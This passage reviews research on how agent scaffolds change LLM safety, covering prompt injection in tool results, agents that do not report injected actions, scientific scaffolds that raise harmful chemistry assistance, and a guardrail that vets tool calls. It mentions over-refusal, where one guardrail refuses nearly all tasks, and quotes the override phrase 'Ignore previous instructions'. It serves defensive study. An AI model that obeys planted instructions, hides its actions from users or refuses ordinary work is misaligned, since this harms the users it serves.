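The wording of a ReAct prompt can also affect test results, even when the loop and action format stay the same. ToolEmu's long prompt includes safety requirements, such as asking the user before a risky call, and tells the agent to work autonomously and ask for help only when necessary. Zhan and colleagues repeated the direct-harm cases with LangChain's short prompt, which has neither. GPT-4's attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 11.0% of valid outputs, and Mistral 7B's from 13.4% to 0.9%. For one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, it rose from 30.6% to 87.6%. The safety instructions therefore had no consistent benefit,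 and a result for "the ReAct agent" on a weak model may apply only to the prompt tested.

InjecAgent also puts the attack at a fixed point, right after the first tool call. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) points out that real attackers control only some data sources, which the agent may reach early or late in a run. It also notes that earlier tests used only one limit on the number of turns. An attack that fails in a five-step run might succeed in a longer one.

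An attack's success rate also doesn't measure whether the agent tells the user what it did. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* separates successful attacks that the agent reports in its final reply from those it doesn't mention. A clerk who reads "260 tiles, and I made the refund" can at least try to reverse the payment.

### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations:

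- a single direct call
- a ReAct loop
- an agent with a critic, which reviews the answer once
- a *map-reduce* scaffold, which splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them and combines the results.

The questions test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, agreement with whatever the user seems to think, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the others came from the wrong version of Gemini.

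The average safety score was 75.9% with a direct call, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had registered that differences of up to two percentage points would count as negligible. ReAct and the critic are both within two points of the direct call.

Much of the loss with map-reduce seems to come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually left the answer options out of the partial questions. In a follow-up, putting them back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models, and none of it for Llama 4. In a separate experiment, Gringras used a scaffold that included the whole question in every call. For multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without this scaffold. For open-ended questions,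 the count was 837 with it and 843 without.

Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions had a much larger effect. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on matched questions. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the increase includes any effect of the change in scoring.

Malformed answers had the opposite effect from the one in InjecAgent, because Gringras's main analysis counts an unreadable answer as unsafe. The table shows how ReAct changed each model's score on the multiple-choice questions, in percentage points, with the unreadable answers counted as unsafe and with them left out:

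| Model | Unreadable, direct | Unreadable, ReAct | Change, counted as unsafe | Change, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 0.2% | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 1.0% | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2% | 3.3% | +3.9 | +4.1 |
| Llama 4 | 1.7% | 0.1% | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.5% | 2.4% | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Whether ReAct seems to make Gemini less safe or more safe depends on whether unreadable answers are counted as unsafe. One of the three services that supplied Gemini's answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and unreadable answers were about five times as common there as on the others. Some of the answers counted as unsafe were therefore probably just cut off.

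Thoughts can also mislead an automatic scorer. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. One reason is that an agent's long reasoning about a request can look like partial compliance with it.

The small average effect of ReAct is convincing for this kind of test, but the agent had little to do. Its only tools were a calculator, a text search over its own prompt and a place to write notes, and it used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. Gringras compares this setup to chain-of-thought prompting. In a check on 200 questions, asking five models to reason first changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, also a small effect. These tests don't measure whether an agent with access to email will obey a planted instruction.

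The averages also hide differences between models, as they do for capability scores. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse at resisting the user's opinion and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better, so the average barely moved.

### Scaffolds for scientific work

Larger effects appeared when the scaffold had a specialised job. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without five published scaffolds for scientific research. The requests asked for ways to make a compound more harmful. The researchers tried each one three times and counted it as a success for the requester if any of the three answers gave harmful help. For plain requests without any trick, the scaffolds changed the success rate by the following numbers of percentage points:

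| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With only 50 requests, each one changes the score by two percentage points, so small changes aren't meaningful, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.2, for example, gave harmful help on one request without a scaffold and on 36 with DrugAgent.

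GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four models, kept refusing plain requests in every scaffold. But when an attacking program rewrote each request in response to the model's answers, the program's success rate rose from 2% without a scaffold to between 8% and 30% with one. Against GPT-5.5, it rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the scaffolds is responsible, because the instructions, the extra context, the tools and the repeated model calls all changed together. So the results don't show that a loop of thoughts and actions makes a model less safe. Scientific scaffolds don't always make a model less safe, since STELLA didn't. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work.

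The paper also separates refusals from answers that fail for other reasons. An agent that crashes halfway through a dangerous request has given no harmful help, but Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors won't remain a reliable protection as models improve.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

A critic can also check whether an action is safe before the tool runs. Sun and colleagues call their critic a *guardrail*. Their agents run a ReAct loop with native tool calls and write a sentence or two explaining why they make each call.

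The guardrail receives the user's task, the history, the available tools, the stated reason and the proposed call, and returns one of three responses. "Proceed" lets the call run, and "refuse" makes the agent decline and stop. With "update", the scaffold returns written feedback and the agent revises its step before any tool runs. In the tile shop, the feedback might be that the refund instruction came from the lookup, not the clerk, and the agent could drop the refund and still report 260 tiles.

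An agent gets up to three revisions. In 93.4% of cases where the guardrail asked for an update, one further revision settled the matter.

The main test pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool at any point, and the task succeeds only if the agent completes all of the user's original work. These are the results, in per cent, for instructions planted in tool results:

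| Model | Attack success, ReAct | Attack success, with guardrail | Task success, ReAct | Task success, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 6.1 | 36.4 | 81.3 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 60.2 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

Safety and usefulness improved together here because a hijacked agent usually fails its original task too. GPT-5.1 gained little in task success because it already resisted most attacks. Averaged over the four models and a second kind of attack, which puts the instruction in the user's own request, attack success fell from 74.5% to 10.4% and task success rose from 28.5% to 68.6%.

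The written feedback alone doesn't explain the result. Sun and colleagues put an older guardrail, TS-Guard, in the same position around Qwen3-32B. Attack success fell even further, to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 0.6% of its tasks and refused in 94.6% of cases. Judged only by attack success, this nearly useless agent would seem safer. The new guardrail is a 9-billion-parameter model that they trained on about 5,300 tasks to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one with a harmful part. Before this training, the same model blocked slightly more attacks but let agents finish far fewer tasks.

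On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes openly harmful tasks, the picture is less favourable than the summary score suggests. The average harm score, which gives partial credit for partly completed harmful tasks, fell from 47.8 to 13.1. Sun and colleagues combine it with performance on harmless tasks in a helpfulness and safety score,

$$HS = \frac{2B(1-H)}{B+(1-H)}$$

where $H$ is the harm score and $B$ the score on harmless tasks, both between 0 and 1. This average rose from 62.4 to 80.9 on a scale of 100. But solving for $B$ gives

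$$B = \frac{HS\,(1-H)}{2(1-H)-HS}$$

and with the published values, the score on harmless tasks fell for all four models:

| Model | Harmless tasks, ReAct | Harmless tasks, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | 91 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 74 |

The combined score rose for three of the models because harm fell more than usefulness did. GPT-5.1 had the lowest initial harm score, and its combined score fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.7. On the 51 ordinary tasks from the injection test, with no attack present, agents with the guardrail did nearly as well as those without it, so the loss of usefulness seems to depend on the kind of task.

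The main injection results also come from two fixed wordings, both containing "Ignore previous instructions". An attacker who knows about the guardrail could write a less obvious injection. The guardrail also reads the same contaminated history as the agent.
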